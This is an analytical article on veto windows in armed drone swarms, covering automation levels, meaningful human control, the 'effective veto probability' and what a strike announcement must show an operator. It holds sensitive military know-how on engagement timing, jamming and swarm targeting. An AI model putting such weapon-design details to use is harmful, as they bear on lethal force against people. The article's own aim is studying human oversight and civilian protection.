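# Veto windows for drone swarm engagements: management by exception and its limits

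## How a veto window works

A veto window is a set period between a weapon system's announcement of an attack and the attack itself, during which a human can stop it. If nobody objects in that time, the attack normally goes ahead. Engineers who study automation call this management by exception. Under the stricter alternative, management by consent, the machine acts only after a human approves.

The difference between approving strikes and vetoing them matters most for drone swarms. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) defines a swarm as at least three unmanned platforms that work in coordination, under one command authority, towards a shared objective. One person can approve every strike by three drones, but with thirty, approval can become the slowest step in the attack. A veto window removes that step because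 the person has to act only when something looks wrong. It also means that a strike may go ahead without anyone having looked at it.

Such a scheme has two roles, commander and operator, and one person may fill both. The commander authorises the mission and sets its limits, including the length of the window. The operator watches the announcements, each a message about one intended engagement (one attack on one target), and can veto any of these engagements.

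### Levels of automation

The usual way to place a veto window among other arrangements is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 1978. Each step up hands more of the work to the machine. In the form that later writers mostly use, it runs like this:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and does everything without help |
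| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the human a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the human |
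| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

At level 5, a strike goes ahead only if the operator approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. The operator's silence at level 6 looks the same whether it comes from agreement, distraction or a frozen screen. At level 7, the operator learns of the strike too late to stop it.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, match management by consent to level 5 and management by exception to level 6. Their simulator had a level 6 mode, in which veto boxes appeared up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired. But a system designed for level 6 can work as level 7 in practice if the window is too short or the operator is too busy to use it. With a two-second window, for example, the operator gets a notice that he can't act on.

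A single number also rarely describes the automation of a whole system. Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as a set of nested loops, with flying the aircraft innermost, navigation around that, and the management of mission and weapons outside both. Each loop can be automated to a different degree, so a drone may fly and navigate by itself and still wait for a person before it fires. A veto window concerns the outer loop, so readers can infer little about whether a drone has one from the word "autonomous".

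Military writers more often talk about a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, define the first two. With a human in the loop, the system can't proceed without the operator's decision. With a human on the loop, it can proceed alone, but the operator can supervise and alter what it does. Management by consent therefore puts the human in the loop, and a veto window puts the human on it. People generally say "out of the loop" when the operator has no chance to intervene before the strike, which covers level 7 and above.

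Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich divide on-the-loop supervision into three kinds, according to when the human can intervene. In synchronous supervision, which includes the veto, the operator watches in real time and can intervene at once. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets constraints before the system starts to decide, as with the commander's limits. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a 2026 experiment in which three countries had to agree on what a swarm could and could not do before it took any action. In asynchronous supervision, such as a review of the day's strikes, a person reviews actions periodically or afterwards and can change only later ones.

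Not everyone follows these definitions. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a product called Fury, which redirects drones and sequences their actions autonomously while a human stays "in the loop for supervision". By the definitions above, that human is on the loop. What happens when the operator does nothing is therefore better evidence of the operator's role than the label in a brochure or news story.

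### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a swarm is searching a road for military vehicles, and one drone's camera passes over a truck.

An engagement begins with detection, when software on the drone picks out a truck from the background. The software then classifies the object by assigning it to a category, such as "military truck", usually with a confidence score. Misclassifying a farmer's truck as a military one is the typical kind of error that a veto is supposed to catch.

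The next step is target assignment, the choice of which drone attacks which target. In a swarm, this choice can change in flight. *Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* (Hambling, 2026) describes software that lets drones share their positions and current targets, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. Suppose the operator did not veto the first drone's attack, and two minutes later a second drone takes over from a different direction, with a bus now beside the truck. The old announcement no longer describes the strike, so the designers have to decide whether a handover triggers a new one.

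The veto window opens when the system sends an announcement to the operator's screen. To veto in time, the operator must leave enough of the window for the review time, the seconds he needs to judge one announcement. If the window is 30 seconds and the review takes 10, he has to start by second 20, and somewhat earlier in practice because the announcement and the veto both take time to travel. If he is still busy with another announcement at that point, he can't finish the review in time to veto, even though the window is still open on his screen.

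When the window closes without a veto, the system commits by releasing the weapon or sending the drone into its attack. The last moment of recall is the latest time at which an order to abort still prevents the hit. It coincides with commitment for an unguided shell, but can come much later for a drone that flies itself into the target. The drone in Hambling's article has a range of 25 kilometres and a flight time of 20 minutes, which works out at about 21 metres a second if it uses all of both. At that speed, it would need about a minute and a half to fly two kilometres. An attacking drone may well fly faster, but this rough figure shows that the time for recall can be longer than the window itself.

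The time left for a recall is that flight time minus the radio link delay and the time the drone needs to disarm or turn away. The operator must also still be watching, and by then he has probably moved on to the next announcement. Recall therefore mainly helps when new information comes in, for example when someone else reports that the truck is not military.

### The choices that designers have to make

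Two schemes with the same window length can behave very differently, mostly because of the timeout default, which is what the system does when the window closes without an answer. If the system proceeds, the scheme is management by exception, and strikes go ahead unreviewed when the operator is overloaded. If it holds, the scheme is management by consent with a deadline, and the swarm misses targets when the operator is overloaded. The screen might look identical in both cases, with the same picture and countdown. A commander could also mix the two, so that the swarm proceeds against a radar in open desert but holds against any vehicle in a town, though this only works if the software sorts targets and places correctly.

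Designers must next decide whether the operator can pause the clock. A pause lets him delay a strike when he has doubts but no firm ground for a veto, and while it lasts the engagement is back under management by consent. But the target may leave, and a small drone with 20 minutes of flight time can't circle for long. Designers also have to decide whether a pause stops one engagement or all of them, and what happens when it runs out, since a pause that ends in an automatic strike only lengthens the veto window.

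Recall after launch can apply to a single drone or to the whole swarm. Lorenz Meier, the chief executive of Auterion, which makes the software in Hambling's article, told him that its safety system can arm and disarm the entire swarm at will. That is useful in an emergency, but if only one of 30 strikes is unlawful, disarming the whole swarm also stops the 29 lawful ones.

A veto window depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. When the link fails, a drone can attack anyway, hold its position, or go home. Meier told Hambling that with his product, a drone that has lost all contact still tries to carry out its attack. If a person has already picked that target, the drone is carrying out a human decision. With a veto window, the same rule would be much worse, because the strike would go ahead with the operator unable to object.

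Jamming makes the problem worse. According to Meier, as Hambling reports, a jammer needs relatively little power to cut the link between a nearby drone and an operator many miles away, while the links between drones that fly close together are much harder to cut. A swarm could then lose its operator and still coordinate its attacks. A cautious design would start the clock only once the operator's station confirms that the announcement has arrived, and would hold whenever the link drops. That lets the enemy stop the swarm by jamming it, which is presumably why a military customer might not want such a design.

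### What public accounts show in late 2026

The best-known US test took place on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. According to Auterion (2026), one operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets at the same time with live warheads. The drones ran Nemyx, the company's swarm software. Auterion called the test an early preview of Swarm Forge, a US Department of War programme for finding and testing new ways of fighting with AI.

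The more detailed accounts of the three drones describe control closest to consent, although a report in the Polish technology outlet Chip.pl that one soldier supervised them could be read as management by exception. According to Auterion's statement, the operator assigns the objectives and authorises the lethal effects, and the software then handles navigation, formation and the final approach. In Hambling's description, the operator clicks on each of the three targets and the drones do the rest. This is in one respect stricter than level 5, because the person picked the targets rather than merely approving a list from the machine. Neither account mentions an announcement followed by a countdown. The ability to disarm the swarm is a stop control, which many weapons could have without a veto window.

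A later exercise, known as JPMRC, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. By Auterion's account, the company assembled a 20-drone swarm in under a week. In one simulated engagement, the operator marked four light vehicles on the screen, and the drones attacked them without further input. Again, the operator chose specific targets before the attack. Auterion is a vendor describing its own product, and it does not explain what an operator could do in the minutes between marking the targets and the drones hitting them.

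The other US effort to watch is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one person direct many kinds of unmanned vehicle. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million in January for systems that turn a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led one of the organising groups, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. A person needs that understanding to use a veto, but could have it without having a veto. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the competition's later phases include target acquisition and engagement, where the question of a veto arises.

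In a 19 November 2026 update, relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Department said the software should let operators "task, manage and understand" autonomous systems and that it places the operator "at the center". This account doesn't indicate whether a strike would need approval or would go ahead unless someone objected. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each reduced the operator's workload. One easy way to reduce it is to stop requiring approvals, so this criterion doesn't favour consent and may favour exception. The Department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

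So the public record describes operator consent for the Auterion tests, but neither consent nor a veto window for the Orchestrator. There isn't enough evidence to call either of them a veto-window swarm, though that could change as the programmes grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robotic systems to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes covers building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, but doesn't mention how an operator approves or stops a strike.

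Swarm sizes are growing too. Meier told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, that the company had shown swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps and expected "way higher numbers". He has a commercial interest in predicting larger swarms, but 22 is already many more than the three in Florida, and clicking on every target gets harder as the number rises.

### A running example

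In this example, one operator supervises 30 drones, and each drone announces one engagement every ten minutes. The veto window is 30 seconds, and an engagement proceeds if the operator doesn't veto it in that time. The operator needs 10 seconds on average to review an announcement.

The figures are illustrative and don't describe a real system. Thirty drones is slightly more than the largest swarm Meier mentions, and 30 seconds was the longest warning in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator. The ten-minute interval is the most artificial figure, because a drone that destroys itself in its attack can't announce another attack. A steady rate requires either that replacements keep arriving or that the drones drop munitions and stay in the air.

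Together the 30 drones send an average of three announcements a minute, which would keep the operator busy half the time.

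## What makes a veto meaningful

An operator who is busy half the time may not have the swarm under control, even if he seems to. He could be spending his 10 seconds on a picture too blurred for anyone to judge, or pressing the veto button after the radio link has failed.

People who debate autonomous weapons call the standard at stake "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group called on the UK government to commit to such control over individual attacks. Article 36 (2016) later derived the idea from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what is going on, isn't in control in any real sense.

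Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person in a room who has to press a button each time a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but his control is "far from meaningful". With a veto window, the weapon fires each time the bulb goes on unless he presses the button. If the bulb is still his only information, he has no more control than before.

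### Six conditions

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe two imaginary weapons. A human has a say in the initial framing of targets for both, and the weapon then decides on the specific target. After that, nobody can override Weapon A, while a human can override Weapon B but has "a very restricted time in which to veto engagement". Firlej and Taeihagh leave open whether a human controls Weapon B, and say the challenge is to set out when a person is actually able to use the override.

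At least six conditions seem necessary: notice, time, enough information, competence, authority to refuse without penalty, and an objection that really stops the weapon.

Notice means that the announcement reaches the operator while he can still stop the strike. He then needs time to judge whether he should. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the US advocacy group ARI, would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack people or platforms and the attack itself. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. ARI relies partly on studies of drivers who take over from automated cars. These drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of the situation, and they gain little more after seven. But locating other cars is a different task from judging whether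 a truck is military, so the driving figures are probably a poor guide to review time. ARI also cites a Patriot air-defence operator who had less than ten seconds before his missile hit a friendly Tornado jet, and who in practice was only a "witness". It is therefore hard to argue that five seconds is enough, and ARI presents it only as a minimum.

Proposals differ on how much information an operator needs for a veto to be meaningful. Article 36's 2013 list covers the target area, why the system suggested the object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers critical of autonomous weapons, went further in 2014 and demanded "full contextual and situational awareness". Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult. They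 ask for enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and they allow the operator to rely on what other people have already decided. Their standard seems more workable, though it still rules out showing the operator only a label and a confidence score.

Information helps an operator only if he can use it. He needs to know what military trucks look like from above, and he needs to have been told which errors this particular classifier tends to make, such as whether it often mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes.

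An operator also needs the authority to veto, which is easier to overlook. Suppose he vetoes a strike on a truck that turns out to carry rockets, and his commander reprimands him, but nobody checks the strikes he let through. He will soon learn not to veto. Clear grounds for a veto would protect him, but Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidelines in the 2012 US directive on how an operator should use the override. They write of the operator's "right (or duty)" to use it, a difference that matters to someone who expects to be blamed.

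Finally, the veto has to take effect. The signal must arrive while the drone can still be recalled, and the drone's software must act on it. In a swarm, the veto must also apply to the target and not just to one drone. Otherwise the software could assign the same target to another drone, and the strike would still go ahead.

### The effective veto probability

The six conditions combine into one number, the effective veto probability. This is the chance that the operator reviews a wrongful engagement in time, recognises it as wrongful and actually stops it:

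effective veto probability = P(reviewed in time) × P(error recognised, given review) × P(objection takes effect, given recognition)

For a veto to be meaningful, the operator needs enough notice and time to review the engagement, enough information and competence to recognise an error, and the authority and technical means to stop the weapon.

Suppose an operator reviews 90% of wrongful engagements in time, objects to 70% of those he reviews, and 95% of his objections stop the strike. Out of 100 wrongful engagements, he fails to review 10 in time and wrongly lets another 27 pass. He objects to the other 63, but about three of those objections fail. About 60 strikes are stopped and 40 go ahead, even though none of the three rates looks alarming alone.

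Most of the loss here comes from recognition. Reviewing every announcement in time would raise the result only to 0.67, while improving recognition from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.77. A longer window therefore helps little in this case unless the operator uses the extra seconds to look more carefully.

The number of wrongful strikes also depends on how often the swarm is wrong. The 30 drones in the running example send 180 announcements an hour. If one in 50 is wrongful, that makes 3.6 an hour, of which about 1.4 go ahead. The number of lawful strikes the operator stops also matters, because an operator who vetoed everything would prevent every wrongful strike but make the swarm useless.

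Multiplying the factors is valid as long as each is conditional on the one before, but it is a mistake to assume that one can fall without affecting the others. Suppose the swarm gets busier and the operator now reviews only 60% of wrongful engagements in time. A designer who changes only that figure gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.40. But the operator is also hurrying, so he recognises fewer errors, and he decides later, so more of his objections come too late to recall the weapon. If he recognises only 50% of the errors he reviews and 85% of his objections take effect, the veto stops about 26% of wrongful engagements, and roughly three out of four go ahead.

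Testing speed and accuracy separately can also make a system look better than it is. Operators might review 95% of announcements in time when they hurry and recognise 85% of errors when they take care, but they may not be able to do both at once. Doubtful cases probably also take longest to judge. If so, operators review a smaller share of wrongful engagements in time than of all announced engagements.

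Averages over a whole shift have a similar flaw. Suppose the swarm is busy for one hour in five but sends three quarters of its announcements in that hour, and the veto stops a wrongful engagement with probability 0.60 in quiet hours and 0.26 in busy ones. The average over hours is 0.53. But if the same share of announcements is wrong in quiet and busy hours, the average over wrongful engagements, which is the figure that matters to the people targeted by mistake, is only 0.34.

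### Consent, abort and limits set in advance

Unlike a veto window, a consent scheme lets no strike through while the operator is away. But consent isn't meaningful if the operator simply presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out a five-level scale, with human approval at level 3 and a restricted time to veto at level 4, and rejects both. It argues that approval produces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, and that a short time to veto would reinforce that bias and leave no room for doubt. Critics who use this argument against a veto window therefore can't simply recommend an approval button instead.

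An abort stops the whole mission, so an operator who has no other control may well let a doubtful strike pass rather than stop all the others. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar control in the automated defences that at least 30 countries have against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, and switch it off when the situation no longer suits it, without having to press a button for each target.

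Horowitz and Scharre also object to requiring the ability to abort for meaningful human control, because nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. The objection is fair against a rule for all weapons, but a designer who claims that a veto keeps his swarm under control still has to show that the veto works.

Before launch, the commander might confine the swarm to five kilometres of road, two hours, and vehicles that carry missile launchers. These limits hold even when an enemy jams the link or the operator isn't looking, but they don't adjust if a bus stops next to a launcher. Article 36 considers such parameters alone "clearly not sufficient human control", and adds that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operation reduces control by making the outcome less predictable. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes three factors for deciding whether a weapon meets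 the standard: time, geography and discernment. Limits on duration and area bear directly on the first two. Tight limits also help the operator use the veto, because they leave fewer announcements to judge.

### The empty seat

If the operator falls asleep, the announcements keep arriving, the countdowns run out, and the swarm attacks. In the running example, 30 engagements go ahead while the operator sleeps for ten minutes.

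Now suppose the operator is awake, but his screen shows only half of the announcements. If the software picks that half at random, he can review at most half of the wrongful ones, and with the other values as before, the effective veto probability can't exceed 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.33. A better filter would show him the engagements with low confidence scores. If these include 80% of the wrongful ones, the maximum rises to 0.53. But this filter hides the wrongful engagements with high confidence scores, which only the operator could have caught.

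A final test of the veto is to run the same engagements twice, once with the operator and once without, and compare the results. If the outcomes are the same, the veto has no effect. If 50 wrongful strikes happen without the operator and 20 of them still happen with the operator present, the operator has stopped 30 of the 50, which is an effective veto probability of 0.6.

When every announced strike is lawful, even an excellent operator changes no outcome, so those strikes can't show whether the veto works. Testers therefore have to plant announcements of unlawful strikes in a simulation or exercise. A handful can be informative. If an operator had a 0.6 probability of stopping each one, they would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, provided that the five errors don't share a cause, such as a broken camera.

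A veto can pass this test and still be poor. An operator who vetoes at random also changes outcomes, but he stops lawful strikes as well as unlawful ones.

The comparison also assumes that the commander would use the swarm in the same way without an operator, which may be false. He might send it into a town only because someone is watching. If the town produces three times as many wrongful announcements as open desert, and the operator stops 60% of them, there will still be 20% more wrongful strikes than in the desert without an operator. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to automated decisions in general does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability.

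### Does a veto window amount to meaningful human control?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concluded that states seemed broadly to agree on keeping human control over the critical functions of weapons, namely selecting and attacking targets, according to a summary quoted in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the ICRC has also called for new binding rules, but that the international consensus does not extend to what such control requires.

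A defender of veto windows could argue as follows:

1. Humans meaningfully control an attack if a person with enough information and time judges it and can stop it.
2. A veto window gives the operator enough information and time for every engagement, and a button that stops it.
3. An operator who leaves the button alone has judged the engagement and let it go ahead.
4. So humans meaningfully control every engagement.

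The second premise is a factual claim that is true of only some systems, and testers can check it against the six conditions. The third is more doubtful. Article 36 holds that "initiating the attack should require a positive action by a human operator", and by that standard silence is not a decision. The sleeping operator is silent but has judged nothing, which shows why someone might insist on a positive action.

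An operator who studies the truck for 10 seconds, satisfies himself that it is military and takes his hand off the veto button without pressing it has surely made a decision. But the system receives the same input from him as from an operator who is asleep. Designers could add a button marked "reviewed", but it would only improve the records unless the strike waited for the operator to press it, and then the scheme would be management by consent.

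*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) argues that human control should provide a fail-safe, preserve accountability and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. A working veto is a good fail-safe, but an operator's silence serves the other two purposes much less well because it doesn't show whether anyone decided to use force.

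The usual reply is that the commander decided when he authorised the mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version by Roorda, who argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, as long as commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Existing air defences support this reply to some extent, because people generally accept that humans control these systems without approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control belongs at the level of the commander's rules or of the individual attack.

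Article 36 reads the laws of war as requiring humans to judge each attack in the circumstances of the time, so a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. An attack can include several targets, so much depends on how loosely "attack" is defined. If an hour of strikes along a road counts as a single attack, the commander's one decision covers all 180 engagements in the running example. Article 36 warns against defining it that loosely, because a broad judgement made in advance can't take account of who is standing next to a truck when it is struck.

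Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One of them, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts. If there were children at the target, for example, the system would have to detect them and change what it did. Since they count human operators as part of the system, a good veto can supply some of the tracking that the classifier lacks. They call for a reasonable threshold of reliability but don't specify it. An effective veto probability of 0.6 would be hard to accept as tracking if the swarm made frequent mistakes, but perhaps easier to accept if it made very few.

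Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person, in the design or use of the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. They agree with Roorda that a person can have control without being close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that commanders today would meet the condition merely because a procedure requires it, since commanders would have to know so much about the software, its weaknesses and their staff's ability to shut it down.

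The commander's authorisation may therefore be enough for meaningful human control in some cases, such as a short mission over open sea against an unmistakable type of ship. If so, it would be enough without an operator, and the veto adds nothing to the argument. In most other cases, the commander presumably authorises the mission partly because he expects the operator to catch mistakes, so his decision depends on what he believes the effective veto probability to be. If he believes it is 0.95 but it is 0.26 under load, he doesn't understand the system he is sending out, and the tracing condition fails for him too.

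Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap, in which programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who overestimate what it can do. A veto window adds another person on whom the others can rely. The programmers count on the operator to catch the classifier's errors, the operator trusts the classifier because the programmers tested it, and the commander trusts them both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's remedy starts with users' duty to check in advance whether such a system will let them do what they ought to do. In their example, an airline pilot should find out before take-off whether he could override the collision-avoidance system if he had to. For a veto window, the commander could make that check by planting errors among announcements that arrive at the hourly rate he expects in the attack.

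## What the announcement must show

An operator can catch an error, planted or real, only if something on his screen reveals it. If an announcement shows only the words "military truck" and a countdown, he cannot tell a truck loaded with irrigation pipes from one loaded with rocket tubes. The announcement must therefore include what he needs to know before he can object.

For *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), researchers surveyed 26 swarm experts because the field lacked basic work on which questions such a swarm should answer. For a veto, seven questions seem to cover most errors:

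| Question | What the announcement shows | Wrongful strike it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | The most likely label and its closest rival | A strike on a farmer's truck |
| On what evidence? | A picture, its age, and the sensors behind it | A strike on a shadow or a single blurred frame |
| Where is it? | Its position and the mission's boundaries | A strike outside the area that the commander allowed |
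| Who and what is near it? | A wider picture that marks people, clinics and friendly troops | A strike on a military truck that also kills bystanders |
| What will the weapon do? | The danger area around the target | A strike with too large a warhead for the street |
| What has changed since the swarm chose the target? | Movements, new arrivals, a handover to another drone | A strike on a truck whose crew has since surrendered |
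| How many seconds remain? | A countdown | Any wrongful strike that the operator would otherwise leave until too late |

Who is nearby also matters legally, since attackers must take precautions to spare civilians. But this information goes out of date quickly. A bus travelling at 10 metres a second covers 400 metres in 40 seconds, so a 40-second-old picture could show an empty road where the bus is now. The operator needs to know what the scene will look like on impact. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) offers some indirect support for this. Its participants guided a robot swarm from a tablet, and their performance depended heavily on how well they perceived the situation and anticipated what came next.

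### Reasons to agree and reasons to object

An announcement can be accurate and still one-sided. "Military truck, 94%, on a road that enemy convoys use" gives the operator only reasons to agree. To object, he needs to know that the truck might be a farm vehicle, that the picture is 40 seconds old, that no thermal camera has imaged the target, or that there is a clinic around the corner.

According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), swarm interfaces continuously merge video, radar, laser scans and predictions, and the operator must interpret the result before deciding anything. Missing sensors are especially easy to overlook because the merged picture can look complete even when one of its sources has failed.

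The most relevant experiment concerns search and rescue. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed each of 78 crowd workers one of five recorded missions, about 90 seconds long, in which drones explained what they were doing. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers froze each recording after an explanation and asked the viewers what was going on.

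In one recording, a drone misclassified an object on the ground as a person and began to track it. Of the crowd workers who saw this, 87.5% understood what the drone was doing, but five of the seven experts believed there really was a person. The display conveyed the drone's classification well but did little to reveal that it was wrong.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't quite show this because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. Their display's detailed explanations included video frames that supported the drone's decision, which is a natural choice but encourages the viewer to agree. For a veto, the software should also show the frame in which the classifier was least sure.

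Adding more detail doesn't solve the problem either. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of crowd workers followed both events with short explanations and 48% with detailed ones. With about 16 people per recording, that is a difference of only two or three people. The number of events had a clearer effect. Over 80% checked the video, or wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% checked both videos when there were two. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend showing at most four pieces of information, which is fewer than the seven questions above require.

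### What a confidence score leaves out

Designers may be tempted to replace most of this with a single number, such as "military truck, 98%".

A confidence score is calibrated if objects that score 98% match their label 98% of the time. In the running example, a perfectly calibrated swarm could print 98% on all 180 announcements in an hour, and on average 3.6 of them would be wrong. The operator's job is to find the wrong ones, and the score doesn't help him because it is the same on every announcement.

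Calibration can also fail when the swarm leaves the test range. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of military trucks correctly and mislabels 10% of civilian trucks as military. If half of the trucks in the tests are military, 90% of those labeled military really are. On a road where only one truck in 20 is military, the figure falls to 32%, because there are far more civilian trucks to mislabel. A score based on the tests would still show 90%.

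In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) suggest that an operator might reduce a drone's autonomy in weather for which its vision model lacks suitable training. The operator can do so only if he knows what the training covered, so an announcement should show when conditions fall outside that training.

The remaining 2% also matters. It could stand for another type of military truck, in which case the mistake may be harmless, or for an ambulance. The percentages also cover only the categories the classifier knows. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, point out that vision models tend to be "closed world", meaning they learn specific types of objects and struggle with new ones. A model that has never seen a water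 tanker may have to divide its 100% among other vehicles.

A single number can also mix different doubts. CAIRN, the search-and-rescue system that Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose, rates three things separately: how sure it is what an object is, how sure it is what the object implies for the search, and how relevant the object is. It then combines them, in the worked example with these weights:

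combined score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.25 × classification + 0.25 × interpretation

In CAIRN's combined score, "high" counts as 0.8 and "low" as 0.1. Suppose a drone finds a highly relevant object. The score is 0.625 if the object is surely a hat but its meaning is unclear, and also 0.625 if it may not be a hat but its meaning would be clear if it were. The difference may not matter much when CAIRN uses the score to redirect its search, but an operator with a veto would need to know whether to examine the picture more closely or think more about what the object means.

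Agrawal and Cleland-Huang expect people to decide better if they can check the evidence than if they see only a confidence score, though they didn't test this.

### A sample announcement

In the running example, an announcement that answers all seven questions might contain the text below, along with one picture of the truck and one of its surroundings. The details are invented. The reading times assume 238 words a minute, or about four a second, the average that *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates for adults silently reading English non-fiction.

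| Item | Text on the screen | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Military truck carrying rocket tubes; may be farm truck carrying irrigation pipes | 12 | 3.0 |
| Evidence | One daylight camera, picture 40 seconds old; no thermal picture | 10 | 2.5 |
| Place | On road, 300 metres north of bridge | 7 | 1.8 |
| Surroundings | Clinic 140 metres east; two people beside truck | 8 | 2.0 |
| Weapon | Explosive drone; fragments dangerous within 30 metres | 7 | 1.8 |
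| Changes | Truck moved 200 metres since selection; second vehicle arrived | 9 | 2.3 |
| Time | Attack starts in 30 seconds | 5 | 1.3 |
| Total | | 58 | about 15 |

Reading the announcement's text alone takes up half of the veto window. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, so they need roughly 12 to 20 seconds to read it.

The operator also has to look at the pictures and decide. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) explains how to predict how long a routine computer task takes by adding up standard times for its smallest steps. A routine mental act, such as finding something on the screen or checking that it is correct, takes 1.2 seconds. Pointing with a mouse takes 1.1 seconds, and clicking takes 0.2 seconds.

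Suppose the operator turns to the announcement, finds the truck in the first picture, compares it with the label, checks the second picture for people, and decides. These five mental acts take 6 seconds, and clicking the veto button takes another 1.3. The whole review takes about 22 seconds. At three announcements a minute, the operator has 66 seconds of work every minute, so he falls behind even if he never rests.

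This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Kieras excludes complex thinking from his 1.2 seconds, and telling a pipe from a rocket tube is probably harder than remembering a file name. But Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary text, and a trained operator who knows where each item appears might take in a short label at a glance.

Training also has a drawback. In estimating how long it takes to delete a file, Kieras allows a new user seven mental acts and an experienced user only two, mostly because the experienced user no longer checks each step. He notes that such users sometimes make errors as a result. An operator who gets faster in this way has stopped doing the checking that the veto exists for.

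To shorten the review to 10 seconds, the designers would have to cut most of the text. With a dedicated veto key, which takes about 0.3 seconds to press, the five mental acts leave 3.7 seconds for reading, enough for 14 words such as "Military truck, or farm truck with pipes. Picture 40 seconds old. Clinic 140 metres."

Some of the remaining information can go in the pictures, with a pin for the position, a circle for the danger area and a shrinking bar for the countdown. The commander can brief the operator on the warhead before the mission. But the announcement no longer tells the operator that the thermal picture is missing or how the truck has moved, and he will know about the two people only if he spots them himself.

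A ten-second review is therefore credible for a clear case, such as a rocket launcher alone in a field, but not for a doubtful one. Ten seconds is easier to believe as an average, because the mean is 10 if nine reviews in ten take 8 seconds and the tenth takes 28. But the operator would have to start that tenth review within two seconds of the announcement to finish it within the 30-second window.

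### Drones that ask first

Designers could give operators more time on doubtful cases by pausing the veto countdown. When a CAIRN drone finds an ambiguous object, it delays acting and sends the operator the picture, the location, the proposed plan with its rationale, and the expected cost. The 2020 model by Agrawal and colleagues also lets the operator ask for pictures from other heights and angles. An armed swarm designed this way would need the operator's consent only for doubtful engagements.

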